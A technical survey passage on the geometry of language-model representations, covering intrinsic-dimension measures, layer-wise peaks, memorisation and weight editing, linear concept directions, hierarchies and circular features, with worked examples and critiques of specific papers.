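The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is 3 for three equal variances and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. IsoScore is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The related measure RankMe converts the variances into shares pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ and computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which gives 2.4 for this example.

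Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, works it out from the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in a small region of dimension d, the number within distance r grows as r^d. Given r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so

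P(μ > x) = P(r₁ < r₂/x) = x^(−d).

The mean of ln μ is therefore 1/d, so the estimate of d from N points is N / Σ ln μᵢ. The median ratio μ is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The two counts can differ when the data are curved. Points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because they vary equally along both axes, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a short piece of the circle looks like a line. The curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t, sin 50t also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio is 100. The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. If nine directions have variance 1 and a tenth has variance 100, as with a rogue dimension, the participation ratio is 1.2, while TwoNN gives a value near 10 if there are enough points.

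Adding the same offset to every vector changes neither the TwoNN estimate nor the participation ratio, provided that the latter uses centred data. The number of points affects both. After centring, n points can fill at most n − 1 dimensions, which limits the participation ratio. TwoNN relies on nearest neighbours, which are not near in many dimensions. If 10,000 points fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds one point on average has 1% of the full side length in two dimensions, 40% in ten and 83% in fifty. The neighbourhoods then reach the edges of the cloud, and the estimate tends to be too low.

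### A peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three sources (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixed collection of training text) and used the vector at the last position of each passage. Their estimator generalises TwoNN by comparing the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, usually with k around 32, because noise can dominate the distances to the closest points.

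The dimension was in the tens in every model, far below 4,096, and it peaked partway through the network. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the end was usually smaller.

Whether the peak reflects "abstraction", the word used in the title, depends on further tests. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection, the dimension stayed low in all layers. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every token, so token frequency alone cannot explain the peak. Untrained models had no peak either. But shuffling destroys familiar short phrases along with grammar and meaning, and the peak could depend on any of these. A more informative control would keep real phrases of three or four words intact and shuffle the order of the phrases.

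The comparison between normal and shuffled text is also slightly uncertain because Cheng and colleagues chose k by eye for each model and collection, and the values for the two kinds of text sometimes differ by a factor of four (64 and 16 for Llama on Wikipedia articles). They found that halving or doubling k hardly changed the curves, but that check does not quite cover a fourfold difference.

They then trained probes on each layer. Two tasks were to predict surface features of a sentence, its length and which of 1,000 words it contained, and accuracy on both had fallen by the peak. Three others were to detect whether adjacent words had been swapped, two clauses reversed, or a noun or verb replaced. Accuracy on these was at or near its highest during the peak. The performance of linear classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there.

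In OPT, the dimension peaked late and probe accuracy levelled off correspondingly late. This is the best evidence against depth alone explaining the pattern. Depth might otherwise explain it, because a model needs several layers to combine words. Accuracy also stayed high after the peak, when the dimension fell, so holding the information does not require a high dimension. A high dimension may still accompany the step that first computes the information.

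Models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error (p = 0.01). This correlation uses 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three collections, but each model's peak started at nearly the same layer in all three collections. The points therefore amount to little more than five independent cases, and with five cases even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

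In a follow-up, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used the vectors in each layer to predict people's fMRI responses to language. The layers that predicted these responses best corresponded strongly to those with high intrinsic dimension. This supports the claim that the peak layers hold something general about language, but it is again a correlation across layers. They also found that training reduces the number of layers taken up by the first phase, in which the model composes meaning.

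In earlier work, Valeriani and colleagues found semantic information in the low-dimensional valley after the peak, rather than at the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method, since Valeriani's team averaged the vectors of all tokens and tested them with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Why another measure dips in the middle

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, also concluded that middle layers are the most useful. They tested every layer of several models on 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. A middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. A few dominant coordinates might account for part of the gap, since standardising the coordinates largely closed a similar gap in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests.

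In left-to-right models, Skean and colleagues found a "compression valley" in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension. Cheng's team compared the last tokens of thousands of passages, whereas Skean's team found the valley among the tokens of a single text. Skean's team also computed entropy without centring the representations, and one version of this entropy is the logarithm of an uncentred participation ratio.

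Such a measure is very sensitive to one long vector. A text of 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length has an uncentred participation ratio of 100. Making the first vector 100 times longer reduces the ratio to 1.02, even though the other 99 vectors are unchanged. Massive activations at the first token have this effect, and preventing them in the earlier experiment on LLaMA3 8B removed most of the collapse in entropy. The valley is therefore poor evidence that a model compresses the content of a text in its middle layers. The same layer can show a peak when measured across passages and a valley when measured within each passage.

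### Expansion and contraction during training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed RankMe through the training of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. Li and colleagues computed it from the last layer's vectors at the final token of each of 15,000 web passages. Prediction error fell almost steadily, while RankMe went through three phases. It collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. During the collapse, a 7-billion-parameter model produced repetitive text. Li and colleagues call the last two phases entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. The pattern held when they changed the number and length of the passages, although the larger OLMo-2 model later showed further rises and falls.

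Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorisation by comparing Pythia models with an ∞-gram model. The ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from counts of what followed it there. They calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that the Pythia and ∞-gram models gave to answers in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of it and then levelled off or fell slightly.

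This is memorisation only in a weak sense, because the matching stretch had four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. The frequency of such short phrases is a general pattern in the data, so a bit count like the one described earlier would not include it as memory of particular passages. The result is better described as a link between expansion and learning the statistics of short phrases.

Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during the contraction, which Li and colleagues interpret as learning to use long contexts. But a model that sees only a quiz question has to answer from stored facts. The late rise could therefore reflect more memorisation of facts, even though the measure of memorisation had stopped growing by then.

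Across checkpoints of the Pythia models, RankMe had correlations of −0.64 to −0.89 with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Two quantities that both drift over a training run will often correlate, so this is weak evidence of cause. In a more useful experiment on the finished models, Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading principal components of the vectors, and the accuracy of Pythia-1B on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, about the level of guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849.

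The task therefore does not require the directions that hold the most variance, so concentrating variance in them is unlikely to be what improves accuracy. RankMe can also fall without any compression in the ordinary sense. If 100 directions each have variance 1 and the variance of one grows to 50, RankMe drops from 100 to 40, even though the other 99 directions are unchanged.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that ends in a softmax, where they could derive how training changes each direction. Frequent classes separate first, and the space expands as predictions for them become more confident. Rare classes separate later, and their information goes mostly into directions that are already large, because a direction grows at a rate proportional to its current size. RankMe therefore falls. The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common,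 when there were nearly as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced the usual loss. Unequal token frequencies in a narrow space can thus produce expansion and contraction without a switch from memorising to generalising.

Later training also changed RankMe in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RankMe rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences between answers, and fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On mathematics competition problems, the final model did better than the earlier version with 16 attempts each but worse with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

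### Memorised passages and memorised labels

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, used a stricter test, which counts a passage as memorised only if the model, given the beginning, reproduces the rest exactly. He applied it to GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, using 150-token passages from their training data, grouped by how often each occurred there. He treated the tokens of each passage as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's dimension with TwoNN. The estimate was 2.08 for a paragraph from a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of a lakeside town.

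Among passages that occurred fewer than ten times, those with a higher dimension were less likely to be memorised, in models of every size. Between ten and 100 occurrences, the trend held in large models but reversed slightly in small ones. Above 100, it almost vanished. Arnold presents these trends as curves of averages, without correlation coefficients or significance tests.

The vectors came from BERT, not from the GPT-Neo models that did the memorising. The dimension therefore describes how BERT represents the text, and it cannot show how a model stores a memorised passage.

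The estimated dimension may also indirectly measure repetition. When a word recurs in similar contexts, its vectors lie close together, which makes r₁ small and the ratio μ large. If a text would otherwise have a dimension of 10, but one token in five has a near-duplicate ten times closer than its second neighbour, the estimate N / Σ ln μᵢ falls to about 2. Versions of the method that discard the largest ratios would reduce this effect. With only 150 points per text, a modest number of repeated words can matter. Fixing the length removes the bias that arises because longer texts offer more chances for repetition, but texts of the same length can still differ in how much they repeat.

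Repetitive text is often standard wording, such as privacy policies, which tends to have many near-copies. Arnold counted only exact duplicates and acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most memorised content in large collections. The model may have seen near-copies of the low-dimensional passages more often than the count shows, or the passages may be easier to continue from general knowledge of such documents. To test the second possibility, one could compare passages that a model trained on different data predicts equally well.

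Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues had earlier found low dimension and memorisation together in networks that classify images (*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, 2021). They gave a fraction of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They trained several networks, including VGG-16 on images from 100 classes, and analysed the cloud of vectors for each label. Their measure of dimension differs from those described above because it uses only the points that determine where a flat boundary between groups of clouds would go.

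When VGG-16 did best on new images, it grouped many mislabelled images by what they actually showed. By the end of training it had memorised the random labels, and the clouds of images that shared a random label had become smaller and lower-dimensional in the late layers. The early layers hardly changed. A classifier has to bring these unrelated images together to give them the same label. A language model doesn't have to group unrelated inputs this way to recite a passage, so there is little reason to expect the same fall in dimension.

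Stephenson and colleagues also reset the weights of late layers to their values from earlier in training, which restored the network's ability to generalise. This result supports their claim about where the network memorises, but it does not show that a lower dimension causes memorisation, because resetting the weights changes much more than the dimension.

### Removing memorisation from the weights

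In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the geometry of weights to intervene more selectively on language models. Representations form a cloud with one point per token, but in weight space the whole model is a single point, and each direction is a way of changing the weights. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 10,000 outputs has about 41 million independent directions. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from that point in a given direction.

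Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. But when curvature is averaged over many examples, directions specific to one example have lower curvature than directions the examples share. Suppose that each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 1 in a shared direction and 100 in a direction of its own. The average is 1 in the shared direction and only 0.1 in each individual one. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual directions largely cancel out, but contributions to their measure cannot be negative, so averaging dilutes these contributions rather than cancelling them.

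The edit first estimates the average curvature for a weight matrix W from two matrices, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ, where a is an input vector to W and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue sᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue tⱼ, the curvature along the weight component uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately sᵢtⱼ. The edit keeps components in descending order of this product until their products add up to a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. For example, if both matrices have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the products are 16, 4, 4 and 1. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first component, which has 64% of the total.

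Merullo and colleagues applied this threshold to two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with a simpler edit that keeps the largest singular values of each matrix. The table shows how often each model recited memorised text exactly.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
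|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the harder test because BalancedSubnet had not learned from them. Both the curvature edit and the singular-value edit suppressed far more of them than BalancedSubnet did, so the result for this model does not depend on measuring curvature. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, with 27.7% of quotations remaining compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit. Both edits raised perplexity on other text by nearly a fifth. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, although the edit itself does not need passages labelled as memorised.

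The edit damaged other abilities unevenly. The edited model's accuracy was 95 to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86% on questions that required recalled facts, and 66 to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy hardly changed on common kinds of fact but fell more on rarer ones, including by 78% on the chief executives of companies. This supports the doubt about TriviaQA as a measure of generalisation, because recalling facts without a source depended on some of the same weights as recitation.

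The result was clearer in an image transformer that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels for 10% of the images. The edit cut the share of randomly labelled images that received their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that received the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently kept a general method for classifying the randomly labelled images alongside the memorised labels, as the networks in Stephenson's study had before they finished training.

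Unlike the dimension measurements, these edits provide causal evidence that recitation depends on particular weight components. They also suggest why those measurements could miss this dependence. The eigenvectors of A are the uncentred principal components of the layer's inputs, so any shared offset or rogue dimension falls among the leading ones. At layer 22 of OLMo-2, memorised passages produced 23.1% stronger activity than other text in the lowest-curvature half of these directions, while other text produced 26% stronger activity in the highest-curvature tenth.

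If recitation relies on many directions of small variance, they will hardly affect the participation ratio. Ten directions with variance 1 and 1,000 with variance 0.001 have a participation ratio of 12.1, and deleting all 1,000 small ones lowers it only to 10. A model could therefore lose most of its recitations with little change in its measured dimension. Comparing the participation ratio and intrinsic dimension of OLMo-2's vectors before and after the edit would test this.

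## Concepts as directions and hierarchies as right angles

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. It concerns what the directions stand for, whereas counting dimensions only measures how many a set of vectors fills. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three versions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the first, word pairs share a difference vector, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, a linear probe can read a concept, such as whether a text is in French, from a model's vectors. In the third, adding a steering vector changes one concept in the output without changing others.

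Evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the others. Park and colleagues proved how the three versions are connected at the model's final step, where the unembedding turns a vector into predictions.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Let λ be the final vector for a text and γ(y) the unembedding vector of the word y. The softmax then gives

ln(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

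If the difference for every male–female pair is a positive multiple of one vector, γ̄, then the dot product λ · γ̄ gives the log odds for each of these pairs, up to a positive factor. The shared difference vector therefore works as a probe for which word of a pair the model assigns a higher probability. It also avoids some correlations that a trained probe can learn from its data. For example, if the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a trained probe could use maleness to detect French, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

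Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, as language and sex do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A steering vector for sex must also have a positive dot product with the male–female difference vector and a dot product of 0 with the difference vector of every concept causally separable from sex.

The difference vector may fail this condition. Suppose a model with two dimensions has the unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (2, 2) for "roi" and (4, 2) for "reine". The male–female difference is (2, 0) in both languages, and the English–French difference is (2, 2) for both sexes. Each concept therefore has a consistent direction, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Adding (1, 0) to the final vector raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 2. Adding (1, −1) instead raises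 the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the vector that represents a feature and the vector used to read it. A probe can recover "cat" exactly even if the representations of "cat" and "happy" overlap, as long as the probe is perpendicular to the representation of "happy".

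### The causal inner product

Ordinary cosines between unembedding vectors are partly arbitrary, for the same reason as cosines in the residual stream. An invertible change of coordinates can change the angles between concepts while leaving every prediction the same and keeping parallel differences parallel.

Normalisation limits this freedom within the stream, but the learned gains just before the unembedding restore some of it if the model has a separate input embedding table.

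Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product, uᵀMv, that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given enough separable concepts to span the space, this assumption narrows M down to a family with d free parameters. They had no principle for choosing within the family and took the simplest member,

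M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

In the example, the four words have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The inverse of this covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so it maps (2, 2) to (0, 2). The dot product of (0, 2) with (2, 0) is 0, so the two concepts are now perpendicular. The same matrix maps the male–female difference (2, 0) to (2, −2), which is a multiple of the steering vector found above. Under these assumptions, the inverse covariance matrix always maps a concept's word-pair difference to a multiple of its steering vector, so a set of word pairs gives both a probe and a steering vector.

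Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. In the example, whitening turns a parallelogram of four words into a square. The diagonals of a square are also perpendicular, so the difference between "king" and "reine" ends up at right angles to the difference between "queen" and "roi", although each changes both gender and language. Right angles after whitening are therefore weak evidence that a model separates two concepts.

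### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B. They took 22 from a collection of word analogies, including verb forms, plurals and the capitals of countries. Four more were pairs of languages, and the last contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. They could use only single-token words, which ruled out "princess" and left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept.

For each word pair, the researchers averaged the vector differences for the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference pointed along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's pairs were substantially more aligned than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

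Difference vectors can also align because their pairs share a word. The 21 pairs that link things to colours, such as "ant" and "black", probably repeat some colours. When two pairs share a colour, their difference vectors have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the word vectors are random, so the link from things to colours may not have a general direction.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different language pairs. Ordinary cosine similarity did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, although word frequency overlapped with many unrelated concepts under it. On Gemma-2B, cosine similarity failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of Gemma's unembedding space may matter because the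 model also uses these vectors as input embeddings. But a constant offset cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's, so it cannot by itself explain the failure, whereas a few directions of large variance could.

The French–Spanish direction also separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. This is better evidence than the alignment of word pairs, because it tests a direction derived from isolated words on ordinary text.

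They tested steering on 15 unfinished texts that the model would have continued with "king". After "Long live the", adding a strong enough male–female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" over "king" did not change. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", steering made "woman" the most likely next word.

The intervention took place immediately before the unembedding, so it changed the log odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount in all 15 texts. The texts are therefore not independent tests. The result confirms a property of the unembedding vectors but does not show how earlier layers use the concept, which Park and colleagues left to future work.

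### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite to form word pairs with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a vector ℓ for the property of being an animal. After whitening, an ideal ℓ has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of 0 with every other word. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "eagle", adding ℓ would make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", so ℓ would represent more than "animal". The paper sets the length of ℓ so that its dot product with each animal word is ‖ℓ‖².

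The right angles follow from the same requirement. Adding the animal vector should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so it has to be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It is also perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals. The two vectors are therefore not at right angles. If the animal vector were (2, 0) and the mammal vector (2, 1), the difference between them would be (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector, but the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.89.

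The vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are the corners of a flat-sided shape called a polytope. Four members form a tetrahedron. Each level of a hierarchy adds shapes in directions perpendicular to those of the level above.

To test this account, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs that had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each group, they estimated ℓ from some of the words and tested it on the rest. Dividing a word's dot product with ℓ by ‖ℓ‖² should give 1 for members of the group and 0 for other words. For most groups of nouns, held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. Plots of animals, plants, mammals and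 birds showed the predicted right angles. The results for Llama-3-8B were largely similar.

### Right angles for meaningless groups

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2025 blog post, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and polytopes would appear for almost any groups of words. Their simplest example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. They invent a category "blegg" for a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" for a alone. If each token vector has length 1, the vector for "blegg" is the average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 1/3, which is also the squared length of the "blegg" vector, so the step from "blegg" to "lant" is at a right angle to "blegg".

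The post writes the "blegg" vector as a sum instead of an average, which would make its dot product with the step equal to −2. But the rule for the length of ℓ requires the average, so the argument still holds after this correction. The same calculation works for any subset of any group of perpendicular, equally long vectors, whether the subset contains the mammals or the words that begin with "m".

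Gemma-2B represents 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a right angle is informative only if the measured cosine is clearly closer to 0 than this baseline. Even this test may be too weak, because a real effect would also have to differ from what made-up groups produce under the same estimation procedure.

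They ran three controls with the original code:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Words for six emotions, including joy and sadness | Joy words lay near 0 along the sadness direction |
| Five groups of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" | Right angles and polytopes similar to those for animals |
| Animal groups with random, untrained unembedding vectors | Right angles and polytopes again |

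The result for emotions is the least damaging to the 2024 theory. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the theory predicts a dot product of 0 between a property's vector and the vector of a word that lacks the property. It represents the contrast between joy and sadness as the difference between their vectors, which would still allow steering in either direction.

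The other two controls are harder to answer. Polytopes are no better evidence than right angles, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. In a comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader adds that the original plot of animals and mammals had to look as it did, because the mammal words helped determine both axes.

The objection does not apply to the test on held-out words. The average of a group of random vectors has a positive dot product with each vector in the group but a dot product near 0 with a new one. If "mammal" were a meaningless group, as in the shuffled control, held-out mammals would score near 0, but they scored near 1. The evidence supports a common direction for the members of many WordNet groups, but the right angles add little to that evidence.

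### Hierarchy without exact right angles

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchy from how often words appear near one another. It predicts that the first principal components of a set of words separate broad categories and later components separate finer ones. The study found this pattern in word2vec embeddings for symmetric parts of WordNet, and found that it extended to language models.

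A small example shows why this happens. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "cat", "oak" and "pine" have length 1. The cosine is 0.6 between the two animals and between the two trees, and 0.2 between any animal and any tree. After mean-centring, the component that separates animals from trees has a total squared length of 1.2. The components that separate "dog" from "cat" and "oak" from "pine" each have a total of 0.4. If all pairs of words were equally similar, the three values would be the same.

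This order from coarse to fine distinguishes a real hierarchy from an arbitrary grouping, which a right angle does not do. Whitening these four vectors by themselves would erase this order, because whitening makes all the variances equal.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of the category "baseball player". In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) accept the objection of Golechha and colleagues and define a concept as a region instead of a direction. The region for "dog" contains all final vectors for which "dog" is the most likely next token, and a category such as "pet" is the union of several regions.

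The model's predictions determine these regions, so defining them does not require choosing an inner product. Ma and Wolfinger also prove that a flat boundary can separate the regions of any two tokens. This would also be true of a model with random unembedding vectors, so it is not evidence about what training produced either.

### Truth as a direction

Golechha and colleagues point out that pairs of single words cannot easily define concepts such as truthfulness. Researchers have instead looked for a truth direction by training probes on whole statements. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* that a simple linear probe could consistently distinguish true statements from false ones across diverse topics and datasets.

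Transfer between datasets matters because a probe can do well on one dataset without detecting truth. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may only detect that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Such a probe should fail on "Paris is not in Japan", which is true even though "Paris" and "Japan" occur together less often. Success on negated statements, and on topics absent from the training set, such as arithmetic, would be evidence of abstraction.

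As with the bracket-matching models, even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the direction. If it does, intervening along the direction should make the model treat a false statement as true, and intervening the opposite way should make it treat a true statement as false. The second test is needed because a vector that simply makes the word "true" more likely would pass the first.

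### Angles that match human associations

The causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular by design. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) instead treats the ordinary angles between concepts as informative. It uses a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale.

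They averaged a model's vectors over four prompts about each word. For each of 32 scales, they then obtained an axis by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of antonyms. The main tests used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

The words' positions along the axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, from just over 0.3 on the weakest to more than 0.8 on the strongest. The cosines between axes also predicted which scales were correlated in the survey. The first three principal components of the axes explained more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular axes of equal length. A few dominant coordinates could inflate these shares, but would not by themselves reproduce the pattern of human ratings.

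Kozlowski and Boutyline then added one axis to the vectors for a word and asked the model to rate the word on another scale. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, should also make the model more likely to rate it as soft. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two axes was higher. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale.

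The side effects may occur because the model associates beauty with softness, as people do, and infers one from the other, or because the steering vector contains part of the softness axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered with average difference vectors, and in the earlier example with "king" and "queen" such a vector also changed the language. Repeating the experiment with vectors that are perpendicular to every other axis would help distinguish these explanations. If steering towards "beautiful" still made "piano" softer, later layers would have to be making the connection.

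### Movements that models share

A fixed direction for each concept also leaves out the effect of context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this effect in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving". A word's displacement is its vector in one of the other prompts minus its vector in the neutral prompt.

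Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates, because the first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in the displacements. But they also report a mean squared angle of 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians between the displacements and their average direction, or typical angles of about 38 to 50 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. At these angles, roughly 40 to 60% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction. The two results are compatible if the principal components describe variation around the mean, as they usually do. Context therefore seems to move all the words in a common direction while also moving each in its own way.

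The individual part was modestly but consistently related to two properties of the words. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. More concrete words stayed closer to the average direction, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41.

To test whether models share this structure, Hu and colleagues used one model to predict displacements in another. For a held-out word, they measured how similar its displacement in the first model was to those of other words. They then predicted its displacement in the second model by combining the other words' displacements there, weighted by these similarities. The predictions were significantly better than chance, and distorting the similarities made the predictions worse. The method transfers only relations between words, so it works even if the two models use different coordinates.

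Hu and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment to compare each model's displacements with those of Qwen2.5-32B. Similarity to this model correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and not significant. They acknowledge that capability and the quality of training data are hard to separate. The comparison also included smaller Qwen2.5 models, which may resemble the 32B model for reasons that have little to do with capability. Repeating the comparison with a reference model from another family, and leaving out that family's other models, would show how much of the correlation depends on Qwen.

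## Concepts laid out on circles and curves

A single direction suits a concept like maleness, which a word can have to a greater or lesser degree. It suits the days of the week less well, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle, and the months as well. The paper presented these circles as evidence against the part of the linear representation hypothesis that puts every feature on its own line. Later studies found curves for years, temperatures, colours and the number of characters in a line of text. A curve in a model's vectors does not show that the model uses it to calculate, and the evidence on whether it does varies by task.

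### How a search for features found circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = ReLU(Ex), x′ = Dz.

Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. D has more columns than x has dimensions. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and interpret it from the texts that activate it.

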